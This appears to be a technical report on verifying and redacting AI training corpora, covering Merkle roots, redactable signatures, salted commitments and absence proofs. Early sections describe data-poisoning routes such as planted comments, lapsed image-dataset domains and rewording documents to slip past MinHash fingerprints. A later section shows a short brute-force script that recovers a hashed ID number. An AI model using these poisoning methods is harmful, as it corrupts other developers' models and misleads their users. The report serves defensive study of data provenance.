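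Much of the field relies on a single nonprofit crawler, Common Crawl, which regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. This makes some checks easy, because if a trainer records which Common Crawl file a page came from, anyone can look up the page and compare hashes, though they still have to trust Common Crawl's copy.

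Even perfect evidence of origin identifies only the site that sent the text, not its author. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined reader comments, which let strangers put text on a reputable site. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus.

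Sometimes the site's owner is the attacker. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 151 data-poisoning actions by opponents of AI, most of which involved tools that generate text or code for crawlers to collect. A publisher's signature on such a page would still be valid.

### When the dataset is a list of links

To save storage or avoid copyright and privacy problems, some publishers of image datasets release only image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Whoever controls an address at download time decides what the user gets. Domain names expire when the owner stops paying, and then anyone can buy them.

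Carlini and colleagues measured what an attack on ten such datasets would have cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had already lapsed.

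The researchers bought several of the domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

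As a defense, they proposed publishing the SHA-256 hash of each image next to its address, so that the downloader can reject any image that has changed. This stops the attack completely but also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. The researchers still had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched their original hashes, so a strict downloader would have lost 62% of what was still online.

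A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so perceptual hashing offers little protection.

Publishers have adopted the defense unevenly. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Hashes also help only if download tools check them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

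Large text corpora such as FineWeb avoid this attack because they distribute the text itself, so later changes to the original websites don't affect what users download. Users still have to trust whoever collected and filtered the pages.

### Fingerprints that measure similarity

An exact hash shows whether two corpora are identical but not whether they are nearly the same. If a vendor's dataset turns out to be poisoned, other developers may want to know how much of it is in their own data, without exchanging any documents. In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released a tool for this, *Datasig*, which uses the MinHash technique to reduce a dataset to a fingerprint of 400 hash values.

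The tool applies 400 different hash functions to every item and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their overlap, meaning the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. The share of matching values therefore estimates the overlap, with an error of up to about 5 percentage points. In a test comparing the full training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with half of that set, the true overlap was 50% and the estimate was 52.5%. The tool compares individual items exactly, so an article with one changed word counts as a different item.

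A fingerprint of this kind cannot replace the Merkle root. Versions 1 and 2 of the hypothetical corpus overlap by 99.97%, so the chance that all 400 values are the same for both is 0.9997^400, or about 89%. An auditor who relied on the fingerprint would probably miss the removal of the 300 documents.

The fingerprint can just as easily miss poisoned documents that an attacker adds. A new document has only about a 0.04% chance of changing any of the 400 values, and an attacker who has the fingerprint can test each document in advance and reword any that would change one. Signing the fingerprint would not help, because the poisoned corpus would have the same fingerprint. A trainer can publish both the fingerprint, which others can use to look for shared data, and the signed root, which they can use to check exactly which documents the corpus contains.

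## Removing documents while the signature stays valid

Suppose the trainer bought the 1,048,576 documents from a supplier, who signed the Merkle root of the collection on delivery. When the trainer removes 300 of them, the root changes and the supplier's signature no longer verifies. The trainer can sign the new root with its own key, but that signature alone doesn't show a buyer that the remaining 1,048,276 documents are the ones the supplier delivered.

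The supplier may be unable to sign again. *Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) lists signers who are out of reach, keys that have expired, and the cost of each new signature. The original signature may also carry a trusted timestamp, which a new signature could not reproduce. In other cases the supplier shouldn't sign again because the signer must not learn which parts of the data go to third parties, as *Redactable Signatures for Independent Removal of Structure and Content* (Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues, 2012) points out. The supplier could use a list of the 300 withdrawn documents to work out who had objected.

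With a redactable signature, the trainer can remove documents alone, because anyone who holds the signed data can delete permitted parts and adjust the signature to fit without the private key. The content extraction signature (2001) is an early form in which the signer also states which extracts are allowed. *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for content extraction signatures* (Bull, Squire and Zheng, 2004) gives the example of a student who removes the date of birth from a signed university transcript before sending it to an employer.

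### Sign, Extract and Verify

Once the supplier has a key pair, the scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Sign(private key, corpus, policy) returns a full signature.
- Extract(public key, corpus, full signature, documents to keep) returns a signature for the smaller corpus.
- Verify(public key, smaller corpus, its signature) returns yes or no.

Later papers call Extract "Redact". Because Extract takes only the public key, the trainer can run it years after the supplier has gone out of business.

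The policy protects the signer from selective quotation. Bull and colleagues imagine a newspaper extracting an answer without its question from a signed interview with a prime minister. The signer can prevent this by linking the two, so that Verify rejects an extract with the answer alone. The simplest policy uses one bit per document to mark it as mandatory or optional. That takes 131 kB for the hypothetical corpus, and far less after compression if nearly every document is optional.

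A richer policy by Bull and colleagues separates pieces that a user may extract directly from those that may only accompany another piece. A link between two pieces can be mandatory or optional, and applies in only one direction. A supplier could therefore require anyone who extracts an article to include its correction notice, while still allowing the notice to be extracted by itself. The rules have to be compact because a corpus of n documents has 2^n possible extracts, too many to list.

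The supplier has to write the policy before anyone knows which documents will need to be removed. If it marks a document as mandatory and a court later orders the trainer to delete it, the trainer can no longer produce a valid extract. It seems sensible to make documents optional by default and reserve the mandatory mark for things like licence terms. The trainer can still hand over a selection that the policy forbids, but that selection will have no valid signature.

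The supplier also chooses the smallest removable unit. Very small units are dangerous. *Computing on Authenticated Data* (Ahn, Boneh et al.) gives the example "I do not like fish". If each word were a separate unit, anyone could remove "do" and "not" and have a valid signature on "I like fish". Using whole documents as units avoids this, but then the trainer must withdraw an entire document to remove one person's name. Paragraphs may be a good compromise for records that contain personal data.

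### Forgery, privacy and transparency

The definition of unforgeability assumes an attacker who can have the supplier sign any corpora D1, D2 and so on. The attacker wins by producing a corpus D* with a valid signature, where D* is not a permitted extract of any one of them. A scheme is unforgeable if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. An extract keeps the surviving documents in their original order, so a reordered corpus counts as a forgery. So does a corpus that mixes documents from D1 and D2, even though the supplier signed every document in it.

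The definition of privacy uses a guessing game. The attacker picks two corpora that differ only in document 5, which might be a letter about one patient in the first corpus and about another patient in the second. A challenger secretly chooses one corpus at random, signs it, removes document 5 and hands over the result. The scheme is private if the attacker cannot correctly guess which corpus was chosen noticeably more than half the time. The test is demanding because the attacker already knows there are only two possibilities.

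A scheme that is private in this sense can still reveal that something is missing. In *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data*, Brzuska, Busch and colleagues describe a medical record with a blank where an HIV test result would be. The recipient can't read the result but learns that the patient took the test. They therefore define a stronger property, transparency, under which nobody can distinguish a redacted signature from a fresh signature on the shorter record. They prove that transparency implies privacy and that the converse is false.

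Full transparency would probably do more harm than good for the 300 documents. If the gaps are invisible, an auditor cannot tell whether the trainer removed only those 300 or also dropped 10,000 embarrassing ones. Brzuska and colleagues consider privacy sufficient where the recipient already expects redactions, and note that giving up transparency makes a scheme more efficient. Visible gaps do reveal some information, such as the position of each removed document.

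### From separate signatures to one hash tree

In the simplest approach, the supplier signs every document separately, and the trainer deletes the 300 documents and their signatures. But a trainer who has bought two corpora from the same supplier can mix them, and every signature will still verify.

Kissel's *Policy-Based Redactable Signatures* describes the standard fix. The supplier draws one random number r for the corpus, then signs each document's text together with r and the document's position. A verifier can use r to detect documents from another corpus and the position to detect documents in the wrong place. This is secure, but the signatures take up a lot of space. The remaining documents need 67 MB of signatures at 64 bytes each, or 2.5 GB with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard whose shortest signatures are 2,420 bytes.

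A list of salted commitments needs only one signature:

1. The supplier draws a 16-byte salt for each document and computes the commitment H(salt || document).
2. The supplier signs the policy and the list of 1,048,576 commitments as one object.
3. The trainer deletes the 300 documents and their salts but keeps their commitments.
4. The buyer recomputes the other 1,048,276 commitments from the documents and salts, puts the 300 received commitments in the gaps, and checks the supplier's signature on the complete list.
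5. The buyer checks that the policy allows those 300 gaps.

The salted commitments prevent anyone from changing the remaining documents undetected or confirming guesses about the removed ones. The signature covers the whole list of commitments in order, so mixing or reordering them makes verification fail.

The 300 commitments take up 9,600 bytes. Most of the data the trainer must send is the salts of the remaining documents, about 16.8 MB (1,048,276 × 16 bytes). The SD-JWT format for digital credentials uses a similar list of salted hashes, but a credential has perhaps a few dozen fields, so the size of its salts hardly matters.

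The supplier can also make the commitments the leaves of a Merkle tree and sign the root. This helps most when the trainer wants to pass on only a few documents. To pass on one document, the trainer sends it with its salt and a 640-byte inclusion proof, whereas the list would require sending the commitments of all the other documents, about 34 MB. The tree saves almost nothing when the trainer removes 300 scattered documents. If the 300 are consecutive, the trainer can replace them with the hashes of the subtrees they fill, at most 12 hashes.

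An ordinary signed Merkle root already allows this kind of redaction, even if the supplier never planned for it. The trainer can delete a withdrawn document and keep its hash. Without salts, however, the buyer can test guesses about the deleted document against that hash, so the scheme is unforgeable but not private.

### Growing the salts from one seed

Kissel also describes a design from 2002 that avoids sending the salts one by one. The supplier draws a random 16-byte seed and derives two child seeds from it, for example by computing H(seed || 0) and H(seed || 1) and truncating each result to 16 bytes. Each child produces two more seeds in the same way. The 20th level has 1,048,576 seeds, which serve as the salts. A buyer of the complete corpus needs only the top seed to compute them all.

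To remove a document, the trainer has to withhold every seed from which its salt can be computed. These are the seeds on the path from the top of the tree down to that document. The trainer releases the seeds that branch off the path instead. For document 5 of eight, there are three of these:

```
                          x
            A                           x
                                 x             B
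                               C   x
documents 0, 1, 2, 3           4   5         6, 7

x = withheld      A, B, C = released
```

The buyer computes the salts of documents 0 to 3 from A and those of documents 6 and 7 from B, while C is itself the salt of document 4. Nobody can invert the hash function to recover the withheld seeds from A, B or C. The released seeds are at the same positions in the tree as the three hashes in an inclusion proof for document 5.

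For k removed documents out of n, the trainer releases at most about k × log2(n/k) seeds, because the paths share their upper parts. With k = 300 and n = 1,048,576, the formula gives 3,531. The exact maximum, which occurs when the removed documents are spread as evenly as possible, is slightly lower. A line of Python prints it as 3512:

```
python3 -c "print(sum(min(2**level, 300) for level in range(20)) - 299)"
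```

At 16 bytes each, these seeds take up about 56 kB. With the 300 commitments and a 64-byte signature, the total is 66 kB, about 250 times less than with separate salts. The buyer also needs little computation, about four million hashes, to rebuild the salts, the commitments and the tree, although hashing long documents takes more work than hashing seeds.

Smaller units barely increase the size. If the supplier divided each document into 20 paragraphs and the trainer removed one paragraph from each of 300 documents, the formula would give about 4,830 seeds, or 77 kB.

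Kissel claims only unforgeability for this design. A hash function can make collisions infeasible but still leak part of its input, so the scheme's privacy also requires assuming that a hash with a secret random salt reveals nothing about the document. This assumption is common for SHA-256, and the simple commitments earlier in this report also depend on it. The trainer must also destroy its copies of the top seed, since anyone who finds one can compute the salts of the 300 documents.

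A buyer who later has to withdraw 20 more documents can expand the seeds it already holds and repeat the procedure. The trainer may not want this, because the buyer could remove documents selectively and still show the supplier's signature. Samelin and colleagues' own scheme includes an algorithm called Close that lets any holder prevent further removal of chosen parts. More simply, the trainer can list the 300 gaps in its signed statement for version 2. It needs to do this anyway, because a public redaction doesn't identify who performed it.

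### Using the algebra of RSA

RSA signatures can make the evidence even smaller because they can be multiplied together. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. A signature on a hash h is a number s such that s^e leaves remainder h when divided by N. Only someone who knows the primes can feasibly compute s. If s1 signs h1 and s2 signs h2, then s1 × s2 passes the same test for h1 × h2.

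A toy example uses N = 33 and e = 3. The supplier signs three documents with the hashes 2, 5 and 7, and the signatures are 29, 14 and 28. To remove the third document, the trainer multiplies the first two signatures to get 406, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 33. The buyer computes 10^3 = 1,000, which also leaves 10, the product of the first two hashes (2 × 5). The calculation doesn't use the third document, so the trainer doesn't need to send a salt or a commitment for it.

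With a 2,048-bit N, the full signature that the supplier delivers is 268 MB, but the trainer can multiply the signatures for the 1,048,276 remaining documents into a product of only 256 bytes. A buyer who receives only this product cannot remove any more documents, because the buyer has no separate signatures to divide out. Each hash must also cover the policy, a random number for the corpus and the document's position, to prevent mixing and reordering.

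The supplier can shrink the full signature by giving each document its own exponent. Suppose x1^3 = h1 and x2^5 = h2, and the supplier delivers only the product S = x1 × x2. To remove the second document, the trainer computes S^5 / h2, which is x1^5. The trainer also knows h1^2, which is x1^6, and divides it by x1^5 to get x1, a valid signature on the first document alone. These calculations use remainders after division by N. The same method works for more documents as long as no two exponents share a factor.

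Ateniese and colleagues describe another constant-size scheme. The public key contains a number v, and the supplier publishes a y for which

y^(h1 × h2 × ... × hn) = v (mod N).

To remove document i, the trainer replaces y with y^hi, and the buyer leaves hi out of the product. The trainer can remove 300 documents this way in well under a second, and later holders can remove more. Verification is slow because the buyer must raise y to the power of each remaining hash in turn. With 256-bit hashes, that takes about 268 million squarings, or four and a half minutes at a microsecond each.

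This scheme should map each hash to a prime number. Otherwise a forger could search for a false document whose hash divides the product of the signed hashes, and compute a valid signature for it from y. The search gets easier as the number of documents grows. Finding the primes requires extra computation from both the supplier and the buyer.

A large quantum computer would break all the RSA variants. In the hash-based schemes, only the signature on the list or root would need replacing. Since 66 kB is negligible next to the corpus, the smaller RSA signatures don't seem worth that risk.

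### Hiding the gaps

A scheme that hides the gaps cannot number the documents, but it may still have to protect their order. One solution is to sign, for each pair of documents, a statement of which comes first. When the trainer removes a document, it also removes every statement that mentions it, and the remaining statements still fix the order of the other documents. Samelin and colleagues use this method for lists and trace it to earlier schemes, including one by Brzuska and colleagues for trees.

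The number of pairs quickly becomes unmanageable. A flat list of 1,048,576 documents has about 550 billion pairs, and their signatures would take up 35 TB. The scheme by Brzuska and colleagues needs on the order of n² signatures for a general tree of n nodes, but only a number proportional to n if each node has a limited number of children. If the supplier puts the documents in folders with 16 entries each, nested five levels deep, only about 8.4 million pairs of entries share a folder. However, the cryptography does not hide what the layout reveals, so a buyer who knows that every folder started with 16 entries can see that one with 15 has lost a document.

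The scheme by Brzuska and colleagues removes only leaves, one at a time, so a folder can be removed only after everything in it. Removing an inner node while keeping its contents is riskier. Samelin and colleagues attacked an earlier scheme that allowed this. In their example, a medical database lists cancer drugs and preventive drugs under chemotherapy. If someone removes the entries for chemotherapy and the cancer drugs, the preventive drugs appear as the patient's only treatment, and the signature still verifies. In a corpus, the same attack could move documents out of a folder marked as retracted.

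Order can also reveal removed content. Samelin and colleagues give the example of exam results sorted by grade, where deleting the grades still leaves the students ranked. Deleting the quality scores from a corpus sorted by them would likewise leave the documents ranked. Their scheme lets the redactor delete the order of two items separately from the items themselves, but signing and verifying n items still takes O(n²) operations.

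If the order of the documents doesn't matter, the supplier can treat the corpus as a set. *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions* (Derler, Pöhls et al., 2015) does this with a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set. Each document has a witness, a small piece of data that proves it belongs to the set. The supplier signs the accumulator, and the trainer removes a document by deleting its witness. The buyer can't tell how many documents there were originally or where the removed ones stood. *Length-Hiding Redactable Signatures from One-Way Accumulators in O(n)* (Pöhls, Samelin et al., 2012) had already used accumulators to hide the original length, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of documents.

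Signing and verifying can be slow even if the time they take grows only in proportion to the number of elements. Kissel implemented the set scheme by Derler and colleagues in Java, using an accumulator based on pairings, a kind of operation on elliptic curves. At 3,000 elements, signing took about 20 seconds and verifying about 40. If the time keeps growing in proportion, the hypothetical corpus would take about two hours to sign and four to verify. An RSA accumulator was slower. In Kissel's own extension of the scheme, signing 300 elements with one took close to a minute, mainly because of the search for primes. An optimized program would be faster, but Kissel concluded that much larger sets would require faster accumulators or very different techniques.

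That extension lets the supplier enforce a policy made of AND and OR conditions, such as "documents 1 and 2, or document 3". Each document carries a share of a secret, and the buyer can reconstruct the secret only if the surviving documents satisfy the policy. The supplier signs the secret together with the accumulator, so Verify fails without it. The extension made almost no difference to the running time.

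For a million documents, separate signatures look more practical than an accumulator. Kissel notes that the repaired scheme becomes transparent if the supplier signs the random number r and the document but not its position. This version still needs 67 MB of signatures, but at 100 microseconds per check, the buyer can verify all of them in under two minutes.

Someone who also obtains the original corpus can link it to the reduced one through r. Ahn and colleagues define a stronger kind of privacy that prevents this, in which a derived signature looks like a new one even to someone who has the original. Their scheme for quoting text needs about n × log2(n) elements of a pairing-friendly group, or 21 million for this corpus if each document counts as one character. It also allows only unbroken passages to be quoted, so removing 300 scattered documents would leave up to 301 separate quotations.

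The table compares the schemes when 300 of 1,048,576 documents are removed. The sizes exclude the documents, the policy and the list of gaps, which takes up less than a kilobyte.

| Scheme | Data the buyer receives | Signing | Verifying | Positions and number of gaps | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature per document, with position | 67 MB | 1 million signatures | 1 million checks | Visible | Any signature scheme |
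| Signature per document, without position | 67 MB | 1 million signatures | 1 million checks | Hidden | Any signature scheme |
| Salted list or hash tree, separate salts | 16.8 MB | 1–2 million hashes, 1 signature | 1–2 million hashes, 1 check | Visible | Hashes and one signature |
| Hash tree with seed tree | 66 kB | 4 million hashes, 1 signature | 4 million hashes, 1 check | Visible | Hashes and one signature |
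| Product of RSA signatures | 256 bytes | 1 million RSA signatures | 1 million multiplications | Visible | RSA |
| Single RSA value y | 256 bytes | 1 million primes, 1 root | 1 million exponentiations | Visible | RSA |
| Signed pairs in a flat list | 35 TB | 550 billion signatures | 550 billion checks | Hidden | Any signature scheme |
| Accumulator for sets, as Kissel tested it | 1 million witnesses | About 2 hours | About 4 hours | Hidden | Pairings |

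The hash tree with a seed tree is the best choice for the 300 documents because it is small and fast, it uses only well-understood parts, and the buyer can count the gaps.

### Letting a named party replace text

Sometimes the trainer would rather replace a document than remove it, for instance to correct an error. A sanitizable signature allows this. The signer marks certain parts as changeable and names a censor, who can replace those parts while keeping the signature valid. Unlike redaction, which anyone can perform, replacement requires the censor's private key.

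Ateniese and colleagues build their scheme from chameleon hashes. A chameleon hash takes a message m and a random number r, and only the holder of a private key x can find two inputs with the same hash. In the simplest version, the hash is g^m × y^r modulo a prime p, where g is a fixed public number and y = g^x. With p = 23, g = 2 and x = 3, the public value y is 8. The message 4 with r = 5 hashes to 3. To change the message to 7 and keep the hash at 3, the censor uses x to calculate that r must become 4.

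In the simple version, anyone who sees both pairs can compute the key x as (7 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 3, and then make further changes as if they were the censor. Ateniese and colleagues therefore use a different chameleon hash that doesn't expose the key. The supplier signs the fixed parts together with the chameleon hashes of the changeable parts, so the censor can replace a changeable part without changing the signed value.

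On a 2005 desktop computer, signing a message with one changeable block took 44.5 milliseconds, about four times as long as an ordinary RSA signature. Verifying it took 34.5 milliseconds instead of 0.6. Most of that time went to the chameleon hash, which took 33.9 milliseconds. At that rate, making all 1,048,576 documents changeable would have taken the same machine almost ten hours, though a modern processor would be much faster.

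A buyer can see which parts the censor was allowed to change but not whether it changed them. In a dispute, the supplier can prove the change by showing a judge the original text, because only the censor could have produced a second text with the same chameleon hash. The supplier can also assign different censors to different parts, or split the key so that several censors have to cooperate, which could be used to require both the trainer and a regulator to approve each replacement.

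Sanitizable signatures are a poor fit for withdrawing training documents because a dishonest trainer could replace any changeable document with poisoned text, and the supplier's signature would still verify. A redactable signature assures the buyer that every document still in the corpus is exactly what the supplier signed. Ateniese and colleagues suggest putting fixed labels such as "Address (or area):" before the changeable parts of a sanitizable document to tell readers what kind of content to expect. This works for a short field in a form but does little to constrain a whole web page.

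### Use on training corpora

No published system appears to use redactable or content extraction signatures for an AI training corpus. Research on these schemes has mostly dealt with medical records, certificates and other structured documents. In a 2025 review of tools for tracing training data, Balan and colleagues wrote that the field generally relies on metadata, fingerprints and watermarks.

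The closest work addresses an earlier step, finding the documents to remove. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) attaches each author's identity to individual records and preserves it through filtering and other processing. When an author asks for removal, a query returns the affected training records. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, removing whole datasets would have deleted 101 times as much as necessary, compared with 1.3 times for removing the records the query returned. The tracking slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's tools and by 2.1% to 19.0% with Datatrove, another data-processing library.

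Xue's system could supply the list of 300 documents, and a redactable signature could then prove that the trainer removed those and nothing else. This combination is an extrapolation. The sizes and times for a million documents are also extrapolated, from the designs and from small tests. Scale should not be a serious obstacle for the hash-based version, since it needs little more than the Merkle tree that a careful supplier would build anyway.

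Adoption depends mainly on suppliers, because they must generate the seed and salt the documents before signing. A trainer that has already bought a signed corpus cannot add this protection to the supplier's signature.

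## What the evidence reveals about removed documents

If the supplier signed an unsalted Merkle tree, a buyer of the reduced corpus receives the hashes of the 300 removed documents and can test guesses against them in private for as long as they like.

### Guessing from a hash

If the missing text is a nine-digit identity number, a few lines of Python are enough:

```
python3 -c "
import hashlib
target = '15e2b0d3c33891ebb0f1ef609ec419420c20e320ce94c65fbc8c3312448eb225'
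for n in range(10**9):
    if hashlib.sha256(b'%09d' % n).hexdigest() == target:
        print(n)
        break"
```

On a laptop this prints 123456789 after a couple of minutes. A high-end gaming graphics card computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes of short inputs per second, so it can try all one billion numbers in 0.04 seconds. If the number comes at the start of a 1,000-character form letter, trying every number takes about 0.6 seconds.

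Most documents are too long to guess, but the attacker may be able to look them up. If the 300 documents came from the public web, an archive may still have copies. The attacker converts each archived page to the trainer's published canonical form, hashes it, and checks whether the hash matches that of one of the 300 documents. An ordinary server can hash a billion pages of 5 kB each in about an hour. The main obstacle is that the attacker's copy must match the trainer's text exactly.

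Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn't Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024) describes a real example of this kind. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service that had allegedly sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook presumably only had to hash the addresses it already had and look for matches. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counseling and used that to target advertisements.

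A longer hash doesn't help keep removed documents private. *Flexible Redactable Signature Schemes for Trees* (Pöhls, Samelin and colleagues, 2012) concludes that an earlier scheme built on a Merkle tree with hashes like SHA-512 does not preserve privacy.

Publishing only the root can still expose a removed document. Suppose the trainer removes a single letter and a buyer has every other document. The buyer can put a guess into the gap, recompute the root, and compare it with the old root the trainer signed. Each guess takes about 20 extra hashes, so the graphics card could test a billion guesses in roughly two seconds. With 300 documents missing, the buyer would have to guess all of them at once, which is infeasible. Removing documents one at a time is therefore much riskier than removing them in batches.

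### Keeping, leaking and destroying the salts

A secret 16-byte salt gives each candidate document 2^128 possible hashes. The same graphics card would need about 400 billion billion years to try them all for one candidate. Each document needs its own salt. Buyers must know the salts of the remaining documents to verify them, so a single salt shared across the corpus would let any buyer go back to guessing the removed documents.

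After removing the 300 documents, the trainer has to decide whether to keep their salts. If it does, it can later prove to a court exactly what it removed. But it can also still link each hash to a document, as can anyone who steals the salts or obtains them by court order. A leak can't be repaired, because other people already have the old hashes.

Destroying the salts ends the guessing but also destroys the trainer's evidence. If a publisher later claims that the trainer removed a pirated book and called it a privacy request, the trainer cannot open the commitment to show otherwise. The trainer also cannot prove that it destroyed the salts, because nobody can show that no copy of a 16-byte value exists. The supplier generated them and may still have the seed, backups may contain them, and anyone who bought version 1 has both the salts and the documents.

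With a 16-byte salt, an attacker with unlimited computing power could still identify the document by trying every salt with every candidate, because almost certainly only the true document would match the hash. With a 64-byte salt, each candidate would have about 2^256 matching salts, so even that attacker would learn nothing from the hash. The protection from 64-byte salts assumes that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. It also requires the salts to be independent, so the trainer could no longer use the compact seed tree.

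A Pedersen commitment achieves the same without that assumption about the hash. It uses the formula from the earlier chameleon hash, g^m × y^r modulo p, but with a y whose private key nobody knows. In the example with p = 23, the value 3 opened to message 4 with r = 5 and to message 7 with r = 4. Every possible message has a matching r, so nobody can tell from the value alone which message the committer chose. However, a large quantum computer could calculate the private key, and anyone with that key could open the commitment to any message.

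### What perfect salts still reveal

Even with perfect salts, the gaps remain visible, and their positions can hint at what was removed if the supplier sorted the documents. In a corpus sorted by web address, a gap between two pages of a clinic's patient forum probably marks another page of that forum. Brzuska and colleagues warn that several gaps together can reveal more than a single gap. If they all fall where a medical record lists checkups for the same disease, the reader can reconstruct the diagnosis fairly accurately.

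The supplier can prevent this by shuffling the documents randomly before signing. But it then can't give each source its own subtree, which would make changes easier to locate. A supplier of sensitive records should probably shuffle, while one that sells ordinary web pages may prefer the subtrees.

Totals and dates can also reveal information about removed documents. If the signed statements record the number of tokens in each version, anyone can calculate how many were removed. For 300 documents, the difference is only their combined length, but for a single document it is the exact length, which may be enough to identify one article in an archive. If a newspaper reports a complaint on Monday and the trainer publishes a version with one document fewer on Wednesday, readers will connect the two. Monthly batches and rounded totals would make both inferences harder, though the auditor still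 needs the exact number of documents.

None of this protects the removed documents from a reader who has the full text of both versions, because that reader can compare the two and extract the 300 documents. Releasing version 2 then shows which documents somebody wanted removed, which could draw more attention to them than leaving them among a million others. For a corpus that anyone could download, salts protect the removed documents only from people who never obtained version 1.

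### Transparency and unlinkability

A transparent scheme hides the fact that a document was removed, because a redacted signature looks the same as a fresh signature on the shorter corpus. It is therefore also private, since a fresh signature can't contain anything about the missing document. Brzuska and colleagues show that a private scheme need not be transparent by adding a bit to each signature in a private scheme to record whether anyone has removed something. The bit reveals the removal without revealing the removed content.

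Unlinkability protects against someone who also has the original signatures. Suppose two signed corpora become identical once certain documents are removed. The attacker has both originals with their signatures and receives one reduced corpus. The scheme is unlinkable if the attacker can't tell which original it came from. Pöhls and colleagues rate a closely related property, context-hiding, as stronger than the privacy their own scheme provides.

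Transparency is useful when the fact that something was removed is itself sensitive, as with a medical test or a witness's statement. Unlinkability is useful when a supplier sells different extracts to different customers. One hospital might buy patient records without the names, and another might buy the same records without the diagnoses. If both extracts contain the same signed root, the two hospitals can tell that they come from one corpus and match the records by position.

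The salted hash tree has neither property, which suits an auditor who has to count the gaps and link version 2 to version 1.

### Proving that a document is absent

A publisher whose article was among the 300 wants the opposite kind of evidence, a proof that the article is no longer in the corpus. The trainer can provide one by building a second tree over the surviving documents, with the leaves sorted by hash instead of by position. Here are the eight example documents from the start of this report in sorted order:

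```
position      0        1        2        3          4        5        6        7
hash       0298d122 07506a85 4271a26b 46f6ffad  ^ 6e340b9c 96a296d2 b08693ec bc1a0643

|
                              a hash beginning 5a would belong here
```

Suppose the publisher's article has a hash beginning 5a. The trainer sends the hashes at positions 3 and 4 with their inclusion proofs, and the publisher makes three checks:

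1. Both hashes lie under the signed root.
2. Their positions are consecutive.
3. The article's hash falls between them.

If the leaves are sorted, a proof can establish that the article is not in the tree by showing that the leaves that would come just before and after it are adjacent. For the hypothetical corpus, this proof takes 1,344 bytes.

The proof works only if the hashes are sorted. A dishonest trainer could place the article out of order, say at position 7, and the three checks would still pass. An auditor with the complete list of hashes can rule this out by checking the order once. The trainer can also use a sparse Merkle tree instead, which has 256 levels and a place for every possible SHA-256 value. The article's hash then determines its only valid position, and the trainer proves that this position is empty. Almost all of the tree is empty, so the proof compresses to about 700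 bytes.

Both trees bring back the guessing problem because the publisher must be able to compute the article's hash, so the hash cannot include a secret salt. Each proof from the sorted tree also reveals the unsalted hashes of two other documents, and someone who asks often enough could collect the whole list. The zero-knowledge set that Meiklejohn and colleagues use avoids this by computing positions with a secret key. Even then, if a trainer answers only when a document is absent, a refusal to answer reveals that the document is present.

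Like the zero-knowledge set, both trees cover only exact copies, so changing one comma in the article defeats them. Indexing every run of 50 consecutive words would catch partial copies. At 1,000 words per document, the index would have about a billion leaves, and the proofs for one article would take about 1.9 MB. Changing every fiftieth word would still defeat it, as would a paraphrase or a translation. To rule those out, the trainer would have to measure the article's similarity to every document, and somebody would have to decide what level of similarity is too high.

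A document's absence from the declared corpus doesn't show that the training run excluded it or that the weights retain nothing of it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2025) cites evidence that users cannot verify a deletion by inspecting the weights alone.

### Matching private records against a training set

Sometimes the person asking can't show the document either. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would have to show an auditor the records it is trying to protect, which may breach EU data-protection law. The dilemma is perhaps less absolute, since courts can order disclosure under confidentiality, but a bank would have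 good reason to avoid such disclosure.

In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training, and the trainer publishes a commitment to the training set. After training, the auditor checks a zero-knowledge proof that the trainer computed each training step correctly. The auditor also learns which training records are in the bank's set, without seeing their content. This membership check uses zero-knowledge sets, with the trainer's public commitment to each record as the lookup key.

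Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit card customers, using up to 256 records with 23 features each. The protocol identified every record that came from the bank, with no false positives. Each lookup took 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, checking 1,048,576 documents would take about 79 minutes and 21 GB, which is feasible. The proof of training is much further from practical use on language models because it covers only linear and logistic regression. It is also slow, taking the trainer about three seconds per step in the largest test.

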